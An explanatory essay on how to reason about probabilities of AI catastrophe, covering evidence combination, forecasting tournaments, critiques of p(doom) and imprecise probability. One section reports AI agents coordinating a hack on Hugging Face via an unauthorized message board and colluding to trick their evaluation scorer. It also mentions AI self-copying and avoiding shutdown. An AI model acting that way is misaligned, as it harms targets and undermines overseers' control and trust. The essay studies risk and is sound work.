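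The analyst could also leave the opinions uncombined and report the range from 15% to 20%. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty*, a paper on how people weigh arguments, cites work by the philosophers Elkin and Wheeler, among others, for the view that simply aggregating disagreeing experts may overstate precision. Reporting the range represents the disagreement more honestly, but it adds no weight to a conclusion that two experts have reached for separate reasons.

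### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

An analyst can treat an event like an expert's testimony, by deciding which outcome it supports and how strongly. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report, after six days at OpenAI, that the agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorized message board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt was a contractor there. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title, about 1,200 agents used the board and worked together to trick the program that scored them in an evaluation.

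People can read this event in several ways:

- **It supports takeover.** A large number of AI systems worked together against the wishes of the people responsible for them. One of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it "a major warning shot".
- **It supports catastrophe, without favoring takeover or misuse.** A reader of that post suggests that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task. Agents like that would be dangerous in the hands of a criminal as well as on their own.
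- **It supports fine.** People discovered the attack and let outsiders investigate it while the damage was still limited. Readers of the report on LessWrong also discussed one agent that had refused to take part.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that one of these readings is a reliable guide to the future, and a 90% chance that the event tells them nothing. They put 10% on the outcome it supports and 90% on the whole list, and combine this with the illustrative estimate by Dempster's rule:

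| What the event supports | Takeover | Misuse | Takeover or misuse, undivided | Fine | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 15% | 10% | 0% | 45% | 30% |
| Takeover, 10% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 0% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Catastrophe, 10% | 15.7% | 10.5% | 3.1% | 42.4% | 28.3% |
| Fine, 10% | 13.8% | 9.2% | 0% | 49.2% | 27.7% |
| Takeover, 40% | 34.6% | 7.7% | 0% | 34.6% | 23.1% |

Saying "the attack reduced my uncertainty" is not useful, because the unassigned share is about 28% on all three weak readings, whether takeover went up or down. Under Yager's rule, the weak takeover reading would instead increase the unassigned share to 32.5%, because the new evidence conflicts with the speaker's earlier support for misuse and fine.

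The strength is hard to set. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks an investigation should answer, including whether the agents took active steps to deceive people, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the causes. An analyst who answers yes to the first two and no to the last has a reason to choose a figure well above 10%. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so an analyst working from a six-day investigation should probably keep the figure low.

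An analyst also has to count the attack only once, even though the investigators' report, Greenblatt's summary and the blog post all describe it. Someone who updated by 10% toward takeover after reading each of them would reach 27.2% instead of 19.0%.

### Skeptical and concerned forecasters

People can also disagree about evidence before it arrives. In the Forecasting Research Institute report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out what would change people's minds. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them.

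Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and held video calls in which members of opposite groups had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

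| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The arguments changed participants' forecasts very little. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, since each could summarize the other's case well.

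Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. The best question they found was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the 23-point gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by only about one percentage point. Most of that would come from the concerned group lowering its estimate if the answer was no. If the answer was yes, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic gave a yes only a 1% chance.

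Even within the concerned group, some people would worry more after such a finding because dangerous AI had arrived sooner than they expected, while others would worry less because the tests had caught it in time. Analysts can disagree about the Hugging Face attack for the same reasons.

Concerned participants and skeptics would each pay most attention to people on their own side. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, and the median skeptic's wouldn't change. The skeptics would respond more if superforecasters changed their minds.

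The two groups disagreed partly about timing. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or well-being, the medians were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group.

#### Could the groups differ only in their ignorance?

The study can't confirm Lohn's suggestion that the two groups might share a Belief of 0.05% in catastrophe, because each participant gave one probability and a triplet contains two independent figures.

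Choosing a different shared Belief wouldn't make the suggestion much more likely. Under Lohn's formula, the skeptics' Belief can't be higher than their probability of 0.1%, and a concerned group with a Belief that low would have to be at least 99.6% ignorant to report 25%. The concerned group spent weeks defending detailed arguments about why AI is dangerous, which people that ignorant would be unlikely to do.

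Lohn's suggestion looks more realistic if people divide their ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe. The concerned group could then reach a forecast of 25% with a Belief of 0.05% and ignorance of 49.9%. The skeptics could reach 0.1% with the same Belief and ignorance of only 0.1%. In Lohn's own version the skeptics' ignorance is 50%, so the same two forecasts fit very different accounts of how much the skeptics think they know.

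How people expected to update doesn't show how much ignorance they felt. The skeptics' forecasts barely moved for most of the events in the study, but anyone at 0.1% must expect small changes on average, however ignorant they feel. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, such a person can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. Participants in both groups also stressed how uncertain long-range forecasts are, without saying how much of their own figure came from ignorance.

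Lohn expects the groups' Beliefs to differ, and the participants' comments support this. The concerned group were more willing to trust long theoretical arguments, which the skeptics tended to discount. The groups therefore seem to have disagreed about how much weight the evidence for catastrophe deserves, and probably also about the extent of their ignorance.

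## Is there enough evidence about AI catastrophe to support a single number?

Skeptics and concerned researchers argued about AI risk for eight weeks in 2023 and barely changed their forecasts. They may have been stubborn, or the evidence may be too thin to show who is right. Anyone who thinks it is too thin has a reason to leave some probability unassigned, and perhaps to give no numbers at all.

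### Can anyone justify a number to a skeptic?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against such numbers in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They start from the political principle that a government owes people reasons for restricting their freedom, so it shouldn't act on a probability that nobody can explain. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence.

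Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic in three ways: from past cases, from theory, or from personal judgment. They don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability, but they claim that all three ways currently fail for AI catastrophe.

#### Past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock extends the method to more unusual events. He suggests that a Greek exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

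People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for estimating AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps answer the main questions, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention a common answer, close to Knight's, that an event's uniqueness depends on how one defines the class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference is one of degree. A commenter at AI as Normal Technology suggests a better class than most, meetings between peoples with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. The stronger side usually won. But the commenter admits that someone would still have to predict when AI will be smarter than people and when it will be separate from them. The class is much more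 useful for estimating how a conflict might end than whether one will happen.

#### Theory

Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, even though nobody has seen it happen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Some use the number of computations in a human brain to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this method much shakier than those behind asteroid estimates, and they have no bearing on loss of control.

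Without a theory, a forecaster can still break the question into steps. One commenter at AI as Normal Technology gives these probabilities, each assuming the steps before it:

- People build AGI: 95%
- They build powerful AI agents before alignment becomes easy: 65%
- Alignment fails: 20%
- The misaligned AI is able to take over: 50%
- No well-behaved AI stops it: 15%

Multiplying the figures gives about 0.9%. If the last three were 40%, 75% and 50%, the result would be 9.3%, and it would be hard to show that either set is unreasonable. Another reader objects that there are many routes to disaster, so one might happen even if each is unlikely.

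#### Judgment

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters tried for months to change each other's minds. The median AI expert put human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found speculation that anyone might engage in, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

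A reader suggests that if a large part of the national security community gave a 5% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons in the coming year, officials would hardly ignore the estimate for being unscientific. That seems right, though those analysts could probably cite troop movements or intercepted messages, and AI experts have less evidence to cite.

#### Track records

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who can't explain an estimate of a very small risk can't justify it with a track record either, even an excellent one. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G reports anything below 1% as 1%, even a one-in-a-million risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would outscore G on the logarithmic score,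 which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

That figure assumes that F and G answer different questions, so luck in the questions hides the difference between them. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99% of them. On the other 1%, F leads by 0.0025 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. For a 95% chance of F being ahead, they need about

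(1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,080

of these questions about unlikely events, or roughly 108,000 questions altogether. A very large tournament that asked only about unlikely events could therefore expose G.

The problem of tiny probabilities doesn't affect someone who puts takeover at 15%. People routinely check whether events that a forecaster puts at 15% happen about 15% of the time. But this forecaster lacks a record on questions that resemble takeover.

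#### Who has to prove what?

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect most estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. A reader replies that anyone can list possible biases in the other direction. Because Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, they set those biases aside.

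This may be a good rule for governments, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. It amounts to counting the unassigned share as safe, which Ngo called unprincipled.

Several readers of AI as Normal Technology add that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is odd for the essay to claim that restricting AI is likely to increase it. One reader imagines reliable but vague news that aliens will arrive in twenty years, and argues that people would be right to worry even with no past cases or theory to go on.

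Another reader points out that a forecast of AI risk has no clear baseline. Scientists can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming nobody tries to deflect it, but making AI do what its users want is part of building it. Christiano's 50% estimate for a world where nobody tries to avoid a takeover has this problem, since it's unclear what "nobody tries" would mean for a company that wants a working product.

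Narayanan and Kapoor show that someone who puts takeover at 15% can't refute someone who prefers 5%. But their argument gives no more support to 5% than to 15%.

### From laboratory results to catastrophe

Researchers can measure how often an alignment technique fails, or under what conditions an AI system deceives people, but they have no tested model for estimating the probability of extinction from these measurements. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay about p(doom), contrasts this with the early COVID pandemic. At that time, researchers put data on hospital admissions and severe cases into epidemiological models to estimate how many infected people would die, and could then test the models against actual deaths.

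Suppose an alignment technique fails in 5% of laboratory tests, and assume generously that the same rate holds for AI systems powerful enough to take over. The probability of takeover still depends on how many such systems people build and how often a failure ends in takeover. If failures are independent, the results are:

| Powerful systems | Chance that a failure leads to takeover | Probability of takeover |
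|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 100% | 5% |
| 20 | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 100% | 64% |

Measuring the 5% more accurately would barely help in choosing a row. This is probably the best evidential reason for an unassigned share, because it identifies what the speaker doesn't know.

Cosmos Institute also proposes judging whether a probability is useful by whether evidence can correct it. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. If he had been badly wrong, the parish records would have shown it. But if someone puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 30%, neither a catastrophe nor its absence would show that they were wrong.

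The same is true of a single forecast of 17% for a ceasefire. The essay's answer is that the forecaster also makes hundreds of similar forecasts, which people can check together. So the complaint is again that p(doom) lacks comparable cases. The essay also concludes that p(doom) can't be wrong about the world at all, which is too strong. If alignment techniques kept working through ten years of rapid progress, that would be strong evidence against a 95% estimate based on the belief that they were bound to fail.

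A probability doesn't always need a record of past cases. A reader at Cosmos Institute imagines a symmetric die with 1,500 sides that nobody has ever rolled, and gives each side a chance of 1/1,500. Another reader objects that such a die would be almost a sphere, so small manufacturing flaws might matter more than its symmetry. The first replies that 1/1,500 is still the best guess unless someone knows which way the flaws bias the die. This is convincing for the die because nothing distinguishes one side from another, but the outcomes takeover, misuse and fine have no such symmetry.

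### Do the numbers depend on how people describe the future?

According to a more technical argument, even a perfect reasoner couldn't find the right number. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 LessWrong post, calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value on the available evidence. The post uses two analogies for advanced AI as its example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die anyway. Yudkowsky compares advanced AI to an incoming asteroid.

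The post treats each framework as a programming language and reasons as follows:

1. Simpler hypotheses deserve more confidence at the start. A hypothesis whose shortest description takes *k* bits gets a starting weight of 2⁻ᵏ.
2. The length of a description depends on the language. Doom through deceptive AI may be short to describe in Yudkowsky's language and long in Bostrom's. Lengths in two languages can't differ by more than the cost of a program that translates between them, but this cost may be large.
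3. Evidence multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much better one hypothesis predicted the evidence than the other.
4. High-risk and low-risk models both predict a world in which no catastrophe has happened yet. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the odds stay near where they started.

Suppose high-risk models give catastrophe a 90% chance and low-risk models give it 2%. In language A, the high-risk models are 3 bits shorter, so they start with odds of 8 to 1. In language B, the low-risk models are 3 bits shorter, so the odds are reversed. If the evidence favors neither group, a person using A gets (8/9) × 90% + (1/9) × 2% = 80%, and a person using B gets 12%.

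More generally, let *h* and *l* be the two groups' probabilities of catastrophe, *b* the advantage in bits that each language gives to its favored group, and *e* the largest number of bits by which the evidence could favor either side. Leaving out models in neither group, the two answers differ by at least

(*h* − *l*) × (1 − 2/(1 + 2ᵇ⁻ᵉ)).

As *b* grows, the difference approaches *h* − *l*, the whole range in dispute.

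#### Does averaging over models help?

The post argues that averaging over many models does not keep the result stable, because a change of language alters the weights of whole groups of models at once, including the moderate ones that might be expected to steady it.

This holds only if nearly all the moderate models belong to one of the two groups. Suppose instead that a third group puts catastrophe at 30% and is as simple in each language as the simpler of the other two. The third group then has a weight of 8 in both languages, while the first two have weights of 8 and 1 in language A, and 1 and 8 in language B.

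| Case | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| 3-bit advantage, neutral evidence | 80% | 12% |
| 10-bit advantage, neutral evidence | 90% | 2% |
| 3-bit advantage, with a moderate group | 57% | 20% |
| 3-bit advantage, evidence 1,024 to 1 for low risk | 2.7% | 2.0% |

The moderate group almost halves the disagreement, so averaging helps unless the choice of language matters as much for moderate models as for extreme ones. The post assumes that it does, without showing it.

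#### Is the evidence really neutral?

The last row of the table shows how much depends on step 4. Ten independent observations, each twice as likely under low risk as under high risk, would bring the two languages' estimates close together.

The post claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the starting odds unchanged, but that can't be right for every high-risk model. A model with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year gives a thousand safe years a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Only models that place the danger after the thousand years would be unaffected by this evidence. People could also keep adjusting a high-risk model to fit each safe decade, but every adjustment makes its description longer and so lowers its weight.

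The real difficulty is that people disagree about the mechanism of an AI catastrophe, not that one has never happened. Astronomers on a planet that had never been hit could still use physics to predict what would happen if a moon-sized rock struck it. The post accepts this kind of case because nobody disputes how impacts work. With AI, the same news may push people in opposite directions. If a new model finds many unknown security flaws in software, one person may conclude that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it, and another that the warning will lead governments to regulate in time.

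(Step 3 might seem to rule this out, since evidence has the same force in both languages. That is true for any single model. But each language weighs the models within a group differently, so the groups as a whole can respond differently.)

The post compares the gap between the two sides to a random walk. Suppose the gap starts at 6 bits and each observation changes it by one bit. If 40% of observations widen the gap and the rest narrow it, the two sides need 6/(0.60 − 0.40) = 30 observations on average to agree. At 49% they need 300, and above 50% the gap tends to keep growing.

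The post also examines how catastrophe is defined. If "catastrophe" means that humanity permanently loses its potential, no finite stretch of history can prove that it has happened, because people might still recover later. The post shows that any program for sorting futures into "doom" and "not doom" under this definition must get some of them wrong. A deadline removes most of this problem, but some remains in the dated definitions given earlier, because they require that no group of humans *can* take power back.

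The post recommends that rival camps agree in advance on an observable event, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on which way it should move everyone's estimate. Such events are hard to find, since the best question in the 2023 study would have narrowed the gap by only about one point.

In a short forum post, Ben Garfinkel reaches a similar view about starting points without the mathematics. He thinks some people start near 50% and want evidence to bring them down, whereas he starts low and wants arguments to bring him up. He also thinks people can coherently worry about a risk while expecting that understanding it better would probably reassure them. Someone could think there is a 90% chance they will end up putting the risk at 1% and a 10% chance they will end up putting it at 91%. As in the earlier example of the missing safety test, they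 can take the weighted average, which puts them at 10% today.

### How much information do precise numbers carry?

Critics now say that AI is too complex for meaningful numbers, as many people once said about world politics. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested the claim about world politics using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 yes-or-no questions. The forecasts came from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. One question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

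They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error, where lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then divided the probability scale into bands, rounded every forecast to the middle of its band and scored it again. With three bands, for example, everything from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. Two bands correspond roughly to phrases such as "we judge", three to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a scale of words that US intelligence agencies have used.

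| Median increase in error | Seven bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding reduced accuracy most for the best forecasters. Education and skill with numbers hardly predicted who could make fine distinctions, but an hour of training in probability helped. The forecasters gave useful numbers on questions that no formula could answer, so an event's uniqueness alone does not make a number worthless.

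The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish only about 11 levels of probability, or steps of roughly nine percentage points. The illustrative estimate puts takeover and misuse just five points apart, and it concerns events decades away.

In an article on this research, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum reports Friedman as saying that the gains from precision were especially large for very unlikely events. In the paper, this is true of superforecasters but not of forecasters as a whole. For the whole group, rounding every forecast below 15% to about 7% slightly improved the median Brier score and improved the median logarithmic score by 7.5%, so ordinary forecasters who said 1% would often have done better to say 7%.

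The result may not carry over to AI catastrophe. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show what happens over several years. They found similar results for shorter and longer horizons within the tournament, but even the longest was short. The forecasters could also practice on many questions and learn from the answers.

Rounding can destroy only information that a forecaster already has. The study gives people who have a view about AI catastrophe a good reason to state it as a number instead of saying "a serious risk". But it can't show that someone who sees no basis for dividing the last 30% has any information to lose.

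### How well have forecasters predicted AI?

AI progress offers a closer test because some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* (2025) reviews 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table below shows the probability each group had given to each actual outcome. The first three rows cover tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

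| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups, especially the superforecasters, expected slower AI progress than occurred. The four mistakes are not independent, since anyone who underestimated AI in general would have made all of them. The forecasters also expected too much from green hydrogen and from machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology as a whole.

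Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The typical member of either group did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, though taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who must rely on these groups' estimates of AI risk to prefer the superforecasters. The benchmark results weaken that advice. But the Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so nobody can use the results to identify whose p(doom) deserves trust. The evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor on this point.

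Newer checks of AI forecasts are mixed. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that an annual survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Those forecasts looked only a year ahead. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) found that median forecasts for benchmarks were still low and that people disagreed widely. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of one set of hard programming problems by 2030.

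Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this kind because people can build up a record on them. But a good record on AI progress helps with only part of the question. The earlier calculation multiplied an 80% chance of AGI by an 18.75% chance of takeover given AGI, which gave a 15% chance of takeover. Certainty that AGI was coming would raise that estimate only to 18.75%. Keeping the chance of AGI at 80% but changing the second figure to 50% would raise the estimate to 40%, and benchmark scores are little help in choosing that second figure.

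## Is it rational to leave probability unassigned?

The evidence about AI catastrophe is thin, which may explain why people can't persuade one another, but it doesn't show that anyone should refuse to assign it a probability. Orthodox Bayesians think a rational person has a credence in every claim they consider, however little they know about it. Defenders of imprecise probability think a range or set of probabilities is sometimes the better response. This dispute is much older than worries about AI, and most of its examples involve coins, urns and bets.

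### Two coins with the same probability

Suppose you have watched a hundred tosses of a coin you know to be fair, and about half came up heads. A second coin could have any bias, and you have never seen it tossed. You might give heads a 50% chance on either coin, but you would do so for the first because you have plenty of evidence for 50%, and for the second because you have no reason to favor heads over tails.

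You have more evidence about the fair coin, and in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921) the economist John Maynard Keynes called this amount of evidence its "weight". New evidence can make a conclusion more or less probable, but he thought that "something seems to have increased in either case", and that something is the weight. He also denied that people can give every probability a numerical value, according to the *Historical appendix* to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the subject.

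The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) credits the philosopher James Joyce with distinguishing the weight of evidence, which is how much of it there is, from its balance, which is how far it favors one answer over another. The evidence about a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias has the same balance but very different weight. A single credence of 50% in heads shows only the balance. Someone who uses ranges can also show the difference in weight by giving heads exactly 50% on the fair coin and 0% to 100% on the unknown one.

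People who prefer single credences can explain the difference between the fair coin and the unknown coin by how easily each credence changes. If you treat every possible bias of the unknown coin as equally likely, seeing one head raises your credence in another from 50% to 67%. If you had already seen that coin land heads 50 times in 100 tosses, one more head would raise it only to 50.5%. This captures much of what Keynes described, but it gives you no reason to prefer a single bet on the fair coin, because both bets have the same expected value.

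The width of a probability range isn't a reliable measure of how much evidence you have. If one witness tells you that a coin favors heads and an equally trustworthy witness tells you that it favors tails, you have more evidence than before they spoke, but your range may still be wide. Dilation, where a range widens after a person learns something, causes the same problem.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that many people find sensible but that no single set of probabilities can explain. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in a proportion nobody has told you. You draw one marble, and each bet pays as follows:

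| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. They know that 30 of the 90 marbles win bet I and 60 win bet IV, but they don't know the odds for bets II and III.

Let *r*, *b* and *y* be a person's probabilities for red, blue and yellow. If they choose whichever bet has the higher expected payoff, then:

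- preferring I to II means that *r* > *b*
- preferring IV to III means that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and so *b* > *r*

No numbers satisfy both conditions, because bets III and IV are bets I and II with a prize for yellow added to each, and adding that prize can't reverse the comparison between red and blue.

Probability ranges explain these choices. The probability of red is exactly 1/3, and the probability of blue is between 0 and 2/3. Bet I is therefore worth $33.33, bet II between $0 and $66.67, bet III between $33.33 and $100, and bet IV $66.67. A cautious person who compares the lowest values will choose I over II and IV over III.

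That doesn't make the choices rational, and there are other explanations. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people suspect a trick. Someone who thinks the host can fix the urn to suit the bet will expect few blue marbles when betting on blue, and few yellow ones when betting on red or yellow. That person could make Ellsberg's choices with precise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than people usually assume. The urn supports imprecise probability only for readers who would still choose I and IV after ruling out cheating.

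You can also remove the ambiguity by combining two ambiguous bets. If you toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on blue or yellow, your chance of winning is ½*b* + ½*y*, which is exactly 1/3 for any mixture of marbles. The best-known argument against imprecise probability relies on a similar combination.

### Evidence that singles out no number

Joyce argues that when evidence is sparse or ambiguous, a person should refrain from giving precise probabilities rather than divide their confidence symmetrically among the possibilities. Their opinion should contain every probability function that the evidence doesn't rule out, because choosing one would mean claiming to know more than they do.

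Although Elga (2010) opposes this view, *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* includes a memorable example of it. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to defend 54% over 18% or 91% as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. A faster brain or a better computer wouldn't help, because the evidence is so unspecific.

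One orthodox answer is to treat the possibilities as equally likely, but the result depends on how you describe them, as it did when the unassigned 30% was shared equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses ice falling through a cloud to illustrate an argument of this kind by the philosopher Jake Chandler, about quantities that are each other's inverse. Suppose all you know is that the ice takes between one and two hours to fall through the cloud. If every time is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it takes less than an hour and a half. You could also describe the ice by its speed, which is between half the cloud's depth and its full depth per hour. If every speed is equally likely, the chance is 67%. Someone who knows nothing more has no reason to prefer either description. Giving a range from 0% to 100% avoids the choice, but it provides no information about how long the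 ice will take.

The weak step in Joyce's argument is the inference that a person shouldn't hold a precise credence because the evidence doesn't single one out. As Elga points out, a rule that credences must be precise can still let people choose which one to hold. Perhaps 10%, 15% and 20% are all reasonable credences in AI takeover, and a person may hold any one of them.

Joyce's supporters can reply that someone who considers 10% and 20% just as well supported as 15% should not bet as if 15% were correct. This is persuasive if a credence is meant to represent what the evidence supports, because choosing 15% would misrepresent it. It is less persuasive if a credence is a commitment to act in a certain way, since people often make commitments without proof that theirs is the only reasonable one.

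### Small improvements

The illustrative speaker puts the probability of takeover between 15% and 45%, so a ticket that pays $100 on takeover is worth between $15 and $45 to them. Given a choice between the ticket and $30 in cash, they may not prefer either. If they judged the two equally good, raising the cash to $31 would make them prefer it, but they may well remain undecided.

The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes indifference, a judgment that two things are equally good, from indecision, where a person has made no such judgment. Someone with a single credence can be indifferent but not undecided. If a ticket pays $100 when an event happens, someone who gives the event a 30% chance values the ticket at exactly $30 and must prefer $31 to it. Someone at any other figure must prefer either the ticket or the $30.

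Being forced to choose between the ticket and the money does not necessarily reveal the speaker's preference, as a skeptic might claim. If they choose the ticket over $31 on one occasion and $30 over the ticket on another, without changing their mind about AI in between, no single value for the ticket fits both choices.

This is good evidence that people's opinions are imprecise, but weaker evidence that they ought to be. Someone with a precise credence who couldn't tell by introspection whether it was 28% or 33% would also hesitate over both offers, and might stop hesitating if they knew their own mind better. Joyce claims that even a perfectly self-aware person should sometimes remain undecided.

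### Betting at a single price

The oldest argument against leaving probability unassigned comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who tied credence to betting in the 1920s and 1930s. They treated a credence as the single price at which a person would either buy or sell a ticket. On that definition, the illustrative speaker's prices don't add up to $100, so the speaker is exposed to the certain $30 loss described earlier.

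Under this definition, you never have grounds to turn down both sides of a bet. Whatever you expect to lose on one side, you expect to gain on the other, so at least one side is always acceptable. Someone who is unwilling to take either side has no credence in this sense.

But the threat of a certain loss shows only that a person's single prices must add up if they have them. It doesn't show that everyone needs single prices, because separate buying and selling prices protect against that loss just as well.

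The philosopher Jon Williamson defends single prices on other grounds. He thinks separate buying and selling prices reveal little about belief, because people may refuse all but very generous bets for reasons unrelated to what they believe. Kaplan objects that someone who names 80% only because they have to name something may have had no reason to choose 80%.

Single prices can be misleading too. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, consider a bookmaker who must announce one price for a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens. A gambler who already knows whether it will happen can then buy or sell at that price. If the bookmaker's credence is 30% and they honestly announce $30, they lose $70 if the event happens and $30 if it doesn't, an expected loss of 0.3 × $70 + 0.7 × $30 = $42. If they announce $0, their expected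 loss is only 0.3 × $100 = $30. So anyone with a credence below 50% should announce $0. If the bookmaker may set separate prices, the safest plan is to buy only at $0 and sell only at $100. A wide gap between a person's prices may therefore come from fear of a better-informed opponent and have nothing to do with how much they know.

### Elga's two bets

Elga tries to show that a person with a wide range can go wrong without facing a better-informed opponent. Let H be any claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. You will be offered two bets, one right after the other:

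- Bet A: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

You know in advance that you will be offered both bets and that your opinion of H won't change between them. You care only about money, and each dollar matters as much to you as the last. Taking both bets guarantees you a gain of $5.

If your probability for H is *p*, your expected gain is 15 − 25*p* dollars from bet A and 25*p* − 10 dollars from bet B. You should take A if *p* is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. Every number meets at least one of these conditions, so nobody with a single credence will refuse both bets. But suppose your probability is the whole range from 10% to 80%:

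| Probability of H | Bet A | Bet B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$12.50 | −$7.50 | +$5 |
| 45% | +$3.75 | +$1.25 | +$5 |
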